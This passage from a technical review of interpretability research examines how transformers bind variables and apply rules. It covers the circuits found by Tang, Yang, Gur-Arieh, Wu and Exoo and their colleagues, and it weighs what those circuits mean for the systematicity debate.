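If the network finds colours by their positions, swapping the positions of A and B inside it should swap their colours in the answer. Tang and colleagues tested this at the question-broadcast head, the earliest point in the chain. They swapped the position information that the head receives for the two letters and froze the output head's queries, so the pattern from the example stayed the same. In the episode above, red would now carry a 3 and blue a 1, and the pattern 3, 1, 3 should produce red, blue, red.

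After the swap, the output head's attention moved from the correct colour to the one that had taken over its position, as the proposed algorithm predicted. Random shuffles of the position information did not cause this systematic shift. The comparison matters because many kinds of damage could make a head attend to a wrong colour, but the swap moved its attention to the specific one predicted.

The effect on the answers was smaller, with accuracy falling from 94 to 76 per cent. The scores of the correct colours fell and those of the swapped colours rose, a pattern the random shuffles did not reproduce either. Tang and colleagues do not report accuracy under the shuffles, so there is no direct comparison for the 18-point drop.

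If swapping the colours of A and B had fully controlled the network's answers, practically every answer to a two-argument question would have been wrong, because every two-argument function uses the colour of at least one argument. Yet the network kept about four-fifths of its original accuracy. Tang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. The two decoder heads that assist the output head also contribute substantially to the final scores, and the encoder has a second head that does much the same job as the question-broadcast head and was not changed by the swap. When Tang and colleagues removed heads one at a time, none of the removals did much damage, which suggests that several heads support each step.

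The swap is therefore strong evidence about what determines where the output head attends, but weaker evidence about the network as a whole. The other heads may well follow the same algorithm, since many have similar attention patterns, but some could be using a shortcut that happens to give the right answer. Swapping the positions in all the duplicate heads at once would help distinguish these possibilities, but Tang and colleagues leave that to future work. They call their six heads a minimal sufficient circuit, meaning these heads alone can account for the behaviour and each has its own function. However, they do not report how often the network is right when only these six are working, so the claim depends on separate tests of the links between them.

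Tang and colleagues also do not report an experiment that exchanges the positions of B and D in the example "B S D". The exchange should turn the pattern 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, 1, and the answer into red, blue, red. Their evidence for unbinding comes from removing heads and from finding positions in the activations, and neither shows that changing the pattern changes the answer as predicted.

### No single vector for a function

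Researchers have found function vectors, activations that represent a whole transformation, in some language models. Tang and colleagues looked for something similar by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the function from the residual streams and the attention heads' activations at every token position. The probes did no better than chance.

The linear probes' failure is the best evidence against the idea that the network memorised some 60 patterns and learned to recognise them. If it had, it would presumably enter a different state for each pattern, and the probes should have had some success in telling those states apart. But a linear probe detects only what a weighted sum can separate, so the probes could have missed information in a more complicated form.

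The network clearly has information about the function, or it could not answer the questions, but the circuit never gathers this information in one place. Each colour in the example's answer carries one position, and the decoder collects the positions one at a time. A programmer would probably store 3, 1, 3 as a list that other parts of the program could inspect, copy or combine with another list, but the circuit can follow the pattern without building such a list.

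Mondorf et al. (2025) found a different arrangement in a transformer-based language model. They identified a circuit for each of ten string-editing operations and found that similar operations had overlapping circuits. They could also combine circuits to represent more complex abilities. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A model can learn a separate procedure for an operation that always means the same thing, but a fixed procedure for the letter S would be useless because S can mean something new in every episode. Tang and colleagues make a similar distinction between transformations that a model stores in its weights, such as addition, and rules that it extracts from the input. They expect large models to use both.

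### A second network

Tang and colleagues traced the circuit in one network, then trained a second to see whether the result depended on the design. The second network had three encoder layers and three decoder layers, but only four heads per layer. Its task was harder, with up to five arguments per function and answers of up to 16 colours. It reached 96 per cent accuracy, and the same search found heads with all the same roles.

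The only difference was that a single head performed the functions of both the primitive-pairing head and the primitive-retrieval head. These functions are similar because in both, a colour attends to the letter it belongs to. Tang and colleagues suggest that the network merged them because it had fewer heads per layer. Two networks can therefore use the same algorithm but divide it among their heads differently, so a comparison needs to include what the heads do as well as how many there are.

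Chalmers asked in 1993 whether networks reliably develop a systematic mechanism or only happen to have one. The second network is also modest evidence on this question, but two networks are too few to settle it, and both learned from functions that rearrange their arguments in the same general way.

Tang and colleagues say it is an open question whether large language models contain similar circuits. The induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated sequence, is an encouraging precedent. After "ABCAB", it predicts C by finding the earlier B and copying the letter that followed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the same core principle. However, induction is simpler than applying a function, and ordinary text is full of repeated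 sequences, so the circuit for functions might not carry over to large language models as easily.

### Moving the function to the front

The network works across different letters and colours, but only if the question has the right form. When Tang and colleagues moved the function's letter to the front, so that "A S B" became "S A B", performance fell to chance. They conclude that the network always treats the second symbol as the function.

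The network fails on the new order because the function came second in every training episode. Any of the nine letters could be a function, so position was a reliable clue to which one was. A person could adapt to the new order almost at once, especially with an example that used it, but for the network "first" and "third" are the places on either side of the function, and moving the function to the front changes what those places mean.

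The circuit could still be symbolic despite this brittleness. A conventional program that always read the second symbol as the function would also fail on "S A B", yet it would have constituents and operations that depend on their arrangement. The network fails because its roles are tied to one word order. Similarly, someone who understood "John loves Mary" only when the verb came second would have a structured but narrow ability.

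Lake and Baroni's training data had a similar regularity. Their function words came after a single argument or between two arguments, never at the beginning. Their network might therefore fail in the same way, but Goodale and Mascarenhas did not retest it with this change.

### The distance from Lake and Baroni's network

The circuit may not explain the errors that Goodale and Mascarenhas found in 2026, because they tested Lake and Baroni's network, which is larger and does a harder task than the network that contains the circuit.

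| | Tang and colleagues, first network | Lake and Baroni |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in encoder and decoder | 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Training episodes | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Functions in one question | 1 | Up to 3 in the main test |
| What a function can apply to | Single letters | Single words or whole phrases |
| Longest pattern for a function | 5 places | 8 places |

The most important difference is that Lake and Baroni's network has to combine functions. Its most serious failures occurred on a query with three functions, one of which rearranges the results of the other two. The smaller circuit only has to put single colours into the places of one pattern, and it has no step in which the result of one function becomes an argument of another. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that several functions, or nested functions, would need a more complex mechanism. So the circuit does not by itself explain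 the failures in the retest.

The circuit makes some of these failures more puzzling. A scanner head that moved along an example's answer one colour at a time should be able to follow a pattern of any length. Yet Lake and Baroni's network failed at nine repetitions, and networks that had not been trained on patterns of four places had difficulty with them. Either these networks do not work like the smaller one, or they scan reliably only at the lengths they were trained on. The smaller network provides slight evidence for the second possibility, because its output head became less reliable after the third colour and other heads had to contribute.

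The effect of colour is just as hard to reconcile with an ideal version of the circuit. In the retest, it mattered whether the colour that appeared only on its own was yellow or red. It should not matter if a network matches positions and copies whatever colour it finds. But the real heads work with learned vectors, and a position may be harder to separate from one colour's vector than from another's. Tang and colleagues do not report results for individual colours, so it is unclear whether the smaller network has the same weakness.

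Researchers could investigate this in Lake and Baroni's published network. They could choose two versions of a query that differ only in the assignment of colours, one that the network answers correctly and one that it gets wrong. They could then patch activations from the successful run into the failed one, allowing for the change of colours, to help find where the two runs diverge. If the error began where the network retrieves a colour, the network might have a general procedure with an unreliable component. If the two runs depended on different heads from the start, the network would be more likely to have learned several narrower procedures.

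## Circuits in pretrained language models

Tang and colleagues left open whether large language models contain anything like the circuit in their small network. Pretrained models are harder to study because they have far more attention heads and learned from ordinary text instead of puzzles designed to reward recombination. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found heads in several pretrained models that represent a token's role in a pattern largely independently of which token it is. Researchers studying how models recall who loves what, and how they do arithmetic, have found less orderly mechanisms.

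### Binding identifiers and function vectors

This work built on two earlier discoveries. In one, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found binding identifiers, or binding IDs, which are vectors that mark which items in a text belong together. If a text states that Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam, the model adds one such vector to its representations of "Ann" and "pie" and a different one to those of "Pete" and "jam". The model can then answer a later question about pie with "Ann" because the two share a vector. The vector carries no information about the items themselves. Adding vectors is enough to bind items in this way, as it was in Tang and colleagues' network.

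The other discovery was the function vector, an activation that represents a whole task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find the attention heads that produce it, Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer illustrated a consistent task, then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts. If the right answer became more probable again, that head's output carried information about the task.

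A binding ID links particular items, and a function vector summarises what to do with them. Applying a rule to new items requires both kinds of information, and Yang and colleagues studied how a model combines them.

### Three stages on one example

Yang and colleagues' main task uses two patterns, ABA and ABB. Gary Marcus and colleagues used such patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules. The prompt contains two complete examples and a third that lacks its last token. In one illustration, "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest" are followed by "ks ixe", and the answer is "ks". They drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, so associations between particular words don't help.

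Llama-3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, answered 95 per cent of 2,000 prompts correctly. The correct answer always repeats one of the last two tokens, so guessing between them would score about 50 per cent.

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task in three stages. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads work on the complete examples. In "iac ilege iac", such a head compares the second "iac" with the earlier tokens and matches it to the first. It then copies the position of the match within the example, whereas an ordinary copying head would copy information about "iac" itself. The third position therefore receives something like "same as the first item", which Yang and colleagues treat as the variable A. In "ilege iac iac", the final token matches the second item, so it would receive B.

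Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. They attend to the third item of each complete example, which is an A both times, and predict that the next item is also an A. In the later layers, retrieval heads copy the token that fills the role A in the incomplete example, which gives "ks". Programmers call this indirection. The variable is a pointer to something stored elsewhere, and the symbolic induction heads can predict the variable without identifying what it points to.

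The last stage works only if the model has already marked "ks" as the A of its example. Yang and colleagues assume that something like binding IDs does this, but their main experiments study the heads that read the mark, not how the model makes it.

### Separating a token from its role

Yang and colleagues used activation patching between pairs of prompts to find the heads. The table shows a pair in which the same token has two roles.

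| | First prompt (ABA) | Second prompt (ABB) |
|---|---|---|
| First example | iac ilege iac | ilege iac iac |
| Second example | ptest yi ptest | yi ptest ptest |
| Incomplete example | ks ixe | ixe ks |
| Correct answer | ks | ks |

Each complete example ends in the same token in both prompts, but that token is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. The experimenter runs the second prompt, saves a head's output at the third item of each complete example, and writes it into a run of the first. If the output represents the token, nothing should change, but if it represents the role, the model should treat the first prompt as an ABB problem and shift towards "ixe".

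Neither prompt has "ixe" as its answer. A patch that carried over the second prompt's answer would produce "ks", so a shift towards "ixe" has to come from something more abstract than the answer itself.

Yang and colleagues measured the shift with a causal mediation score:

s = [f(c\*, y\*) − f(c\*, y)] − [f(c, y\*) − f(c, y)]

Here f is the model's logit for an answer, c is the original prompt, and c\* is the same prompt with the patch. The original answer is y ("ks"), and y\* is the answer that the hypothesis predicts after the patch ("ixe"). The score measures how far the patch moves the model from y towards y\*. Suppose the logits for "ks" and "ixe" are 12 and 9 before the patch, and 11 and 10 afterwards. The logit for "ixe" minus the logit for "ks" rises from −3 to −1, so the score is 2, although the model still answers "ks". A positive score means that a head pushes the model in the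 predicted direction, but not necessarily that it controls the answer.

To find symbolic induction heads, Yang and colleagues used the same pair of prompts but patched the end of the prompt instead of the examples. For retrieval heads, they kept the rule fixed and swapped the last two tokens, so "ks ixe" became "ixe ks" and the right answer changed from "ks" to "ixe". Only a head that carries the actual token should pass this test.

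The effects appeared where the hypothesis predicted. Patching roles had an effect in early layers at the third items and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, while patching tokens had an effect in later layers, also at the end. Relatively few of the model's 5,120 heads were responsible. With that many heads, some would score highly by chance, so Yang and colleagues set the threshold for each type of head to keep the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent.

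### What the heads attend to and represent

The attention patterns also largely fit the proposed mechanism. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item of an example to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB. Symbolic induction heads attended to the third items of the complete examples, and retrieval heads attended to the token in the incomplete example that was the right answer. The patterns for the first two types of head were sharper in the second example than in the first.

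Yang and colleagues then compared the heads' outputs across many prompts. Outputs that represent roles should be similar when the role is the same, even if the tokens differ, and outputs that represent tokens should be similar when the token is the same, even if the roles differ. The table shows how strongly the measured similarities correlated with each prediction.

| Output of | Role pattern | Token pattern |
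|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The ordering fits the three stages, but the symbol abstraction heads are not free of content. Their outputs were more alike when the tokens were the same, and Yang and colleagues saw traces of this in the symbolic induction heads as well. In the first version of their study, they concluded that the model probably runs an approximate version of the three stages, and suggested that leftover token information might help explain why language models, like people, reason differently about different subject matter.

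The later version softens this with another experiment. A simple decoder trained on the outputs for one set of tokens told ABA from ABB with more than 98 per cent accuracy on a completely different set. Part of each output therefore doesn't depend on the tokens. But the experiment can't show that later heads use only that part, and if they also use the rest, the tokens could still affect the answer.

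### How much depends on these heads

Yang and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For all three types of head, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to reduce the probability as much.

They conclude that the heads are both necessary and sufficient. The ablations support necessity well, at least for each type of head as a group. "Sufficient" here means only that changing a head's output shifts the answer as predicted, not that these heads could solve the task with the rest of the network disabled. Success on the rule task was the only measure, so the ablations don't show whether the heads are specialised for abstract rules or do something that many other tasks also need.

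Symbolic induction heads are a different group from ordinary induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence of literal tokens. Across all the model's heads, the correlation between symbolic induction scores and ordinary induction scores was 0.13 in the first version of the study and 0.11 in the later one. The correlation between symbolic induction scores and function-vector scores was 0.82, later 0.86, so symbolic induction heads seem to be essentially the heads that Todd and colleagues had described. Symbol abstraction heads contribute earlier. When Yang and colleagues measured function vectors at the third item of each example instead of the end of the prompt, the function-vector scores correlated at 0.47 with symbol abstraction scores and at only 0.06 with symbolic induction scores.

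This overlap raises a difficulty for the symbolic interpretation. With only two rules, the third item is an A under ABA and a B under ABB, so a vector that seems to represent the variable B could equally be a label for the rule ABB. The decoder can't separate them, because its only task was to identify the rule. The variables also coincide with positions, since the first item is A and the second is B under both rules. The difference between a variable and a rule label would matter to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because a variable that can recur in many patterns is a constituent, while a label for a whole pattern has no parts, like the node marked "A&B" in their toy network.

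Yang and colleagues also used longer rules (AABA, ABCB and ABCC) to test how symbolic induction heads find the right item in earlier examples. The heads' queries and keys mainly encoded position within the example, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.73. Correlations with the preceding variable were only 0.33 and 0.29, although symbolic heads might have been expected to match on it, since ordinary induction heads match on the preceding token. The symbolic heads therefore seem to find the corresponding position in an earlier example and read off its variable. Tang and colleagues' network also tied roles to positions, and it failed when they moved the function to the front. This doesn't show that Llama would be as brittle, because it was trained on far more varied text.

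Patching between prompts that share no tokens is a stricter test than patching between the original pairs. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families and reports that patches at the induction stage still work in this test. The circuit was present and functional well before the models became accurate. With one example, accuracy was 17 per cent, but patching in activations from a run with more examples raised it to 88 per cent. With no examples, where the prompt contains no clue to the rule, patching raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, adds that injected function vectors raised accuracy with no examples to as much as 86 per cent, largely replacing the induction stage. This is good evidence that the middle stage passes on something that applies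 to any tokens, although a label for the rule would also fit that description.

### Other models and tasks

The first version of the study covered one model, and the published version covers 13, ranging from 124 million to 72 billion parameters. The nine from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families were almost perfect when given ten examples, and all of them had significant heads of all three types, in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had almost no symbol abstraction heads. Some of their heads still passed the tests for the two later stages, so those tests alone don't show that a model has the complete mechanism.

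Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may need a model or training dataset of a certain size. Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 has only slightly more. Another reason for doubt is that Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, attribute such heads mainly to diverse training data.

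Yang and colleagues also tried two kinds of analogy. In the verbal kind, one prompt might pair "rich" with "poor" and "fearful" with "brave", then ask for a partner for "energetic". Another pairs "impoverished" with "poor" and "courageous" with "brave", then asks about "lazy". The answer to both is "idle", but the first prompt uses antonyms and the second uses synonyms, so patching can again separate the relation from the word. The other kind used strings of letters in which one letter changes to its successor or predecessor.

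All three stages appeared in both kinds of analogy, but often in different heads. Scores on the letter strings correlated moderately to highly with scores on the ABA and ABB task. Correlations were lower for verbal analogies, and some were negative, even between synonyms and antonyms.

That result is important to the systematicity debate, though it appears near the end of the study. In a classical system, the same operation applies to any content of the right form, which is supposed to explain why a system with one ability also has related ones. If a model has one set of heads for opposites and a partly different set for synonyms, it could in principle produce one without being able to produce the other. A shared strategy doesn't explain why these abilities occur together unless something in the training or architecture ensures that the model uses it for all related tasks.

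### Finding an item by position or by content

Binding IDs also raise the question of how a model finds the right item in a text with many pairs. Until recently, the usual answer was that it goes by position. As *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recounts, the first pair in the text gets the first identifier, the second pair gets the second, and so on. To answer "Who loves pie?", the model would work out that pie is in the second pair and take the name from there.

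Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed that this holds only for short lists. They designed pairs of texts in which different ways of retrieving an answer lead to different words:

| Place in the list | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
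| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The right answers are "tea" and "pie". The experimenter takes the activation at the end of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and patches it into the first. If the activation carries a position, the model should retrieve the item in second place and answer "jam". If it carries the name "Ann", which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the lexical mechanism, the model should answer "ale", because Ann loves ale in the first prompt. If it carries a pointer to "pie" itself, which they call the reflexive mechanism, the model should answer "pie".

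With 20 pairs or groups in the list, Gemma-2 2B relied on position almost exclusively for the first and last groups. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers, and many of the others came from groups next to the one that the patch pointed to. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more exact, and they had more influence on the answers in the middle.

Which of these took over depended on what the question asked for. Since information passes only forwards through the text, the representation of "tea" in "Tim loves tea" can include "Tim", but not the reverse. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model can look for the item tagged with "Tim". It cannot answer "Who loves tea?" in the same way, because "Tim" isn't tagged with "tea". Instead, it first gets a pointer to "Tim" and then follows it.

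Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the supposed pointer was just the answer, already retrieved. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word that appears nowhere in the original. Patching at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", presumably because the pointer had nothing to point to, but patching one layer later did.

They then combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group i in the list:

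score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

In the formula, p, l and r are the groups picked out by position, by name and by pointer. Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p, so the positional signal spreads to neighbouring groups, and the curve's width depends on where p is in the list. The lexical and reflexive weights also vary with l and r. The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for similarity to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 means identical. A version that used only position, with no spread, scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing that all the groups were equally likely.

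The formula describes the mixture well, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted it to probabilities averaged over 150 interventions for each combination of p, l and r, so it may not describe individual prompts accurately. The general pattern is better supported, since it held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, two of them tested on all ten tasks and the other seven on two. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical mechanism weakened, as did the positional signal for most of the first half of the list.

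Other work also found evidence of a weakness in the middle of a list. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which examines where a proposed mechanism fits a network and where it fails, found that the positional account of Gemma-2 2B fits well at the ends of a list and poorly in between. According to *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), the activation at the question contains an address based on the order of the stated facts, and the addresses for facts in the middle are close together. This resembles the leakage between roles in Smolensky's tensor products, a problem that a memory with separate slots avoids.

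Models can also learn to retrieve items by content instead of position. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compared models trained only on text with models also trained on images, using texts that mentioned up to eight objects. The text-only models retrieved items by position, while the image-trained ones mostly matched the content of the question. The paper calls the second method "symbolic", but the term there means only that the model searches by content. A positional address is at least as close to a variable in the 1988 sense, because it stays the same whatever item it leads to.

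The most awkward finding for systematicity is that the models use different mixtures of mechanisms to answer the two questions about Tim and tea. Both questions concern the same fact, and a person who can answer one can normally answer the other. The models often can too, but their behaviour is then more uniform than the mechanisms that produce it. A long enough text could therefore disrupt one ability more than the other.

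These experiments also use very regular texts, in which every sentence has the same form and nothing changes. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) goes a little further by studying what happens when two boxes swap their contents. It found circuits that preserve much of the full model's performance, but warns that they may leave out backup components. It covers only a single swap, so it can't show whether the same circuits would track things that move repeatedly in a story.

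### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

The strongest contrast to an orderly algorithm is in how language models do arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes their method as a "bag of heuristics". A model that does sums well might instead have learned to add column by column and carry digits, which is a standard example of a symbolic procedure.

The study classifies individual neurons in the multilayer perceptrons by the simple regularities they respond to. One neuron in layer 30, for example, mainly promotes the answers "5", "005" and "05". The study assigns it two heuristics, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for results with a certain pattern of digits. Such a neuron makes a few answers more likely rather than computing a sum, and the model gives the answer with the most support overall. If one neuron favoured results from 4 to 6 and another favoured multiples of 5,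 only 5 would get support from both.

A bag of heuristics like this can be very accurate, whatever method appears in the model's explanation of its answer. But having the right heuristics for one range of numbers is no reason to expect the right ones for the next, as with entries in a lookup table. The two kinds of mechanism are not sharply distinct, because a network with enough overlapping detectors for size and final digits would be carrying out a rough procedure that could be written in a few lines.

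The arithmetic result is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding. It fits Tang and colleagues' distinction between operations a model stores in its weights, such as addition, and rules it takes from the prompt. One model could well use a bag of heuristics for sums and something close to variables for the ABA task, so neither finding is evidence about "reasoning" in general.

### Do complex tasks reuse simple circuits?

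A model could have an orderly circuit for each simple operation and still learn every combination from scratch. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) tested whether a network reuses circuits across the ten string-editing operations described earlier. For each operation, they searched for a small set of neurons that could reproduce the network's answers with every other neuron held at its average value. They first tried the method on transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered every neuron in the known circuits.

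They then tested each circuit on the other operations. "Copy" returns a string unchanged and "repeat" returns it twice, so "repeat" could consist of copying the string two times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Circuit | On copy | On repeat | On swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99 | 0 | 16 |
| Repeat | 90 | 86 | 21 |
| Swap, which exchanges the first and last items | 65 | 0 | 94 |

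The repeat circuit can also perform the copy task, but not vice versa, as one would expect if the more complex circuit contained the simpler one plus additional components. The zeros are harder to interpret because, when Mondorf and colleagues tested the copy circuit on "repeat", they fixed the neurons outside it at their average activations on the copy task, which may have pushed the network towards copying and away from repeating.

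The larger limitation is the network itself, which has about 58 million parameters and which Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch on these operations and combinations of them. Their result shows that a transformer can share parts between related operations when it is trained on little else. Training on general text does less to encourage such sharing.

Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, looked for reuse in a pretrained model, Vicuna-33B. Their problems combine two relations. For example, given that John has an apple and Mary has a dog, the model has to complete "So Mary has a kind of" with "animal", which requires finding what Mary has and then recalling what kind of thing a dog is. Other versions include a negation or ask whether a complete statement is true.

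Ni and colleagues found a core circuit with many parts shared across eight tasks. Certain heads signalled that a statement was true and others that it was false, and disrupting important heads like these substantially affected performance. The heads that signalled true statements also helped the model complete sentences, because they had already responded to the worked example in the prompt. However, the affirmative and negative versions used different heads for the final prediction.

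Vicuna-33B has 60 layers of 52 heads, too many for Ni and colleagues to patch exhaustively. They used a faster approximation based on gradients, chose by hand which connections to follow, and left minor branches out of their diagrams. They also traced only tasks that the model already performed with high accuracy. The hardest problems combined a negation with two relations such as "is a kind of" or "is used for", whereas the example about Mary's dog has only one relation. The models, even GPT-4, scored below 40 per cent on these problems. They are old models, but tracing their failures might have clarified whether the shared circuit breaks down on hard problems or still works while a later part of the network fails to use its output.

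## Training experiments on when binding mechanisms form

Researchers who trace circuits in a pretrained model, as Ni and colleagues did with Vicuna-33B, cannot watch the circuits form or find out whether different training data would have produced different ones. Other researchers have trained small networks from scratch, saved copies during training, and varied the data or the design. Chalmers's version of the necessity test requires this kind of experiment.

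### Learning to follow a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to find the value of a variable in a short program. Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 give a letter a value, either directly, as in "b = 8", or by pointing to another letter, as in "q = b". The last line asks for the value of one letter. Here is a shortened program of this kind:

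| Line | Content | Needed for the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d = 2 | No |
| 2 | b = 8 | Yes |
| 3 | q = b | Yes |
| 4 | a = d | No |
| 5 | z = q | Yes |
| 6 | What is z? | |

The answer is 8, reached in three steps, from z to q, from q to b and from b to 8. Chains in the training programs were one to four steps long, with each length equally common. The other lines were distractors, some of which branched off the chain leading to the answer.

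The network has 37.8 million parameters, in 12 layers with eight attention heads each. After training on 450,000 programs, it answered more than 99.9 per cent of new ones correctly. A second network did about equally well when Wu and colleagues kept a tenth of the letter-digit combinations out of its training data, so the first had not simply memorised which letters go with which digits.

Accuracy rose in two jumps, with long plateaus between them.

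| Phase | Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but has no method for choosing it |
| 2 | 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Mostly gives the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| 3 | 34,000 to 105,400 | Over 99% | Follows the chain |

The shortcut in the second phase works because of how Wu and colleagues generated the programs. Line 1 always contains a digit, since there is no earlier letter to point to. They also favoured long chains, which tend to start near the top. In this phase the network was right more than 90 per cent of the time when the answer was on line 1, and about 65 per cent when on line 2. Five more networks with different random starting points went through the same three phases at similar times.

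### Tracing the digit

To find the mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the digit at the start of the chain, for instance from 8 to 3, and ran the network on the altered program. They then patched activations from that run into the run on the original program, one layer and token position at a time. If the network now answered 3, the patched activation carried the digit.

In the chain from z to 8, the digit first has an effect at the "8" in "b = 8". In later layers it has an effect at the "b" in "q = b", then at the "q" in "z = q", and finally at the question. The digit passes to each line from the line it points to. One head in layer 6 accounts for most of the first step, and heads in layers 7 to 9 account for most of the second and third. One head in layer 8 contributes to both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network represents the links similarly wherever they occur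 in the chain.

At the right-hand side of each line in the chain, Wu and colleagues also found ten directions in the residual stream that predicted the digit and 26 that predicted the letter on the left. They swapped only the digit directions between two programs, and then only the letter directions. The digit swaps had the predicted effect 92 per cent of the time and the letter swaps 87 per cent. This is good evidence of variable binding in the full sense, since the network stores the letter and its value together but either can change without the other. Both percentages exclude programs that the line-1 shortcut can solve.

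An ordinary computer running such a program would keep a table of every letter's current value. Linear probes found no such table in the network. Even at the best layer, probes at the end of each line recovered the complete list of values only 9 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only the relevant bindings. But the question comes last and information passes only forwards, so the network's processing of the earlier lines can't depend on which letter the question is about. It seems more likely that the network keeps most of the bindings, spread over the lines where they occur.

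### The shortcut that stayed

The line-1 shortcut survived after the general mechanism formed. In chains of two or more steps that begin on line 1, the earliest layers still move the digit straight to the end of the program, without passing it along the chain. Patching it there changed the answer more than 80 per cent of the time throughout training. The line-2 shortcut faded. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism developed on top of the line-1 shortcut and overrides it when necessary, though they do not identify what triggers the override.

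The consequences appear when the programs change length, and the test score of 99.9 per cent did not reveal them. The network remained accurate on programs of 2 to 25 lines as long as the answer was on line 2 or later. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. So the network can follow a chain that starts on line 5 of a 20-line program, but often fails if an equivalent chain starts on line 1.

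The trace is also incomplete for the longest chains. In four-step programs, the effect of patching disappears after the second link, although the network still answers correctly. The network was accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, provided that the answer was not on the first two lines. A mechanism that used about one layer per step, starting in layer 6 of 12, could not follow chains that long. The network may instead follow several links at once. If it first connects each line to the line it points to, and then to whatever that line is already connected to, the number of steps it covers can double with every layer. The patching experiments do not test this.

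### One adder for numbers and variables

A classical system applies the same operation to a value regardless of how it gets the value. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether a small transformer learns to do this. Its problems look like "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", where the answer is 36. Sums wrap around at 59, so 42 + 19 is 2. The network could learn separate ways of adding for 17 + 19 and b + 19, or it could look up b and use the same adder for both.

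Exoo and colleagues removed about 30 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 was also missing whenever c was 1. They also kept some letters off one side of the plus sign, so training might include 14 + b but never b + 14. The trained network got 99.4 per cent of the missing sums right, and 99.6 per cent of the sums with a letter on a side where it had never appeared in training. The second result is close to what Hadley called strong systematicity, and it is clear what the training data contained.

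The network has two layers, each with one attention head, followed by a single multilayer perceptron. For b + 19, it works as follows.

1. In the first layer, each number in an assignment attends to the letter just before it. The 17 now carries the label b. The equals sign, where the answer will appear, collects the two items to add, b and 19.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number whose label matches b, which is 17, and to the 19.
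3. The perceptron adds the two numbers.

Exoo and colleagues removed the perceptron from the first layer after finding that the task did not need it, so the addition had to happen in the only remaining perceptron. That perceptron could still have used different neurons for letters and for numbers, but it receives almost the same vector for b + 4, when b is 3, as for 3 + 4, which is strong evidence that it does not. When they also cut out the attention patterns and gave the perceptron only the vectors for pairs of numbers, it got 99.94 per cent of all pairs right.

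The adder itself looks nothing like school arithmetic. The input to one of its neurons, for numbers n and m, is close to

h(n, m) = cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

where k, α and β are constants that training sets for that neuron. Each number becomes a position on a wave, and the waves from many neurons reinforce one another at the right sum and largely cancel elsewhere. The network therefore combines a lookup that a programmer would recognise with an adder that has no digits and no carrying.

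The network learned the adder first, within about 5,000 steps. The lookup formed between steps 5,300 and 5,400, and accuracy on problems with letters jumped. Until about step 15,000, however, the network still failed completely on two-letter sums with b in a position excluded from training. In a second run, the problem letter was k. Stopping training at step 10,000 would have left a network that handled most letters in both positions but one letter in only one position.

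The network had to be trained on about a quarter of the number pairs before it could solve the rest, and two-letter sums had to be at least a fifth as common in the training data as sums without letters.

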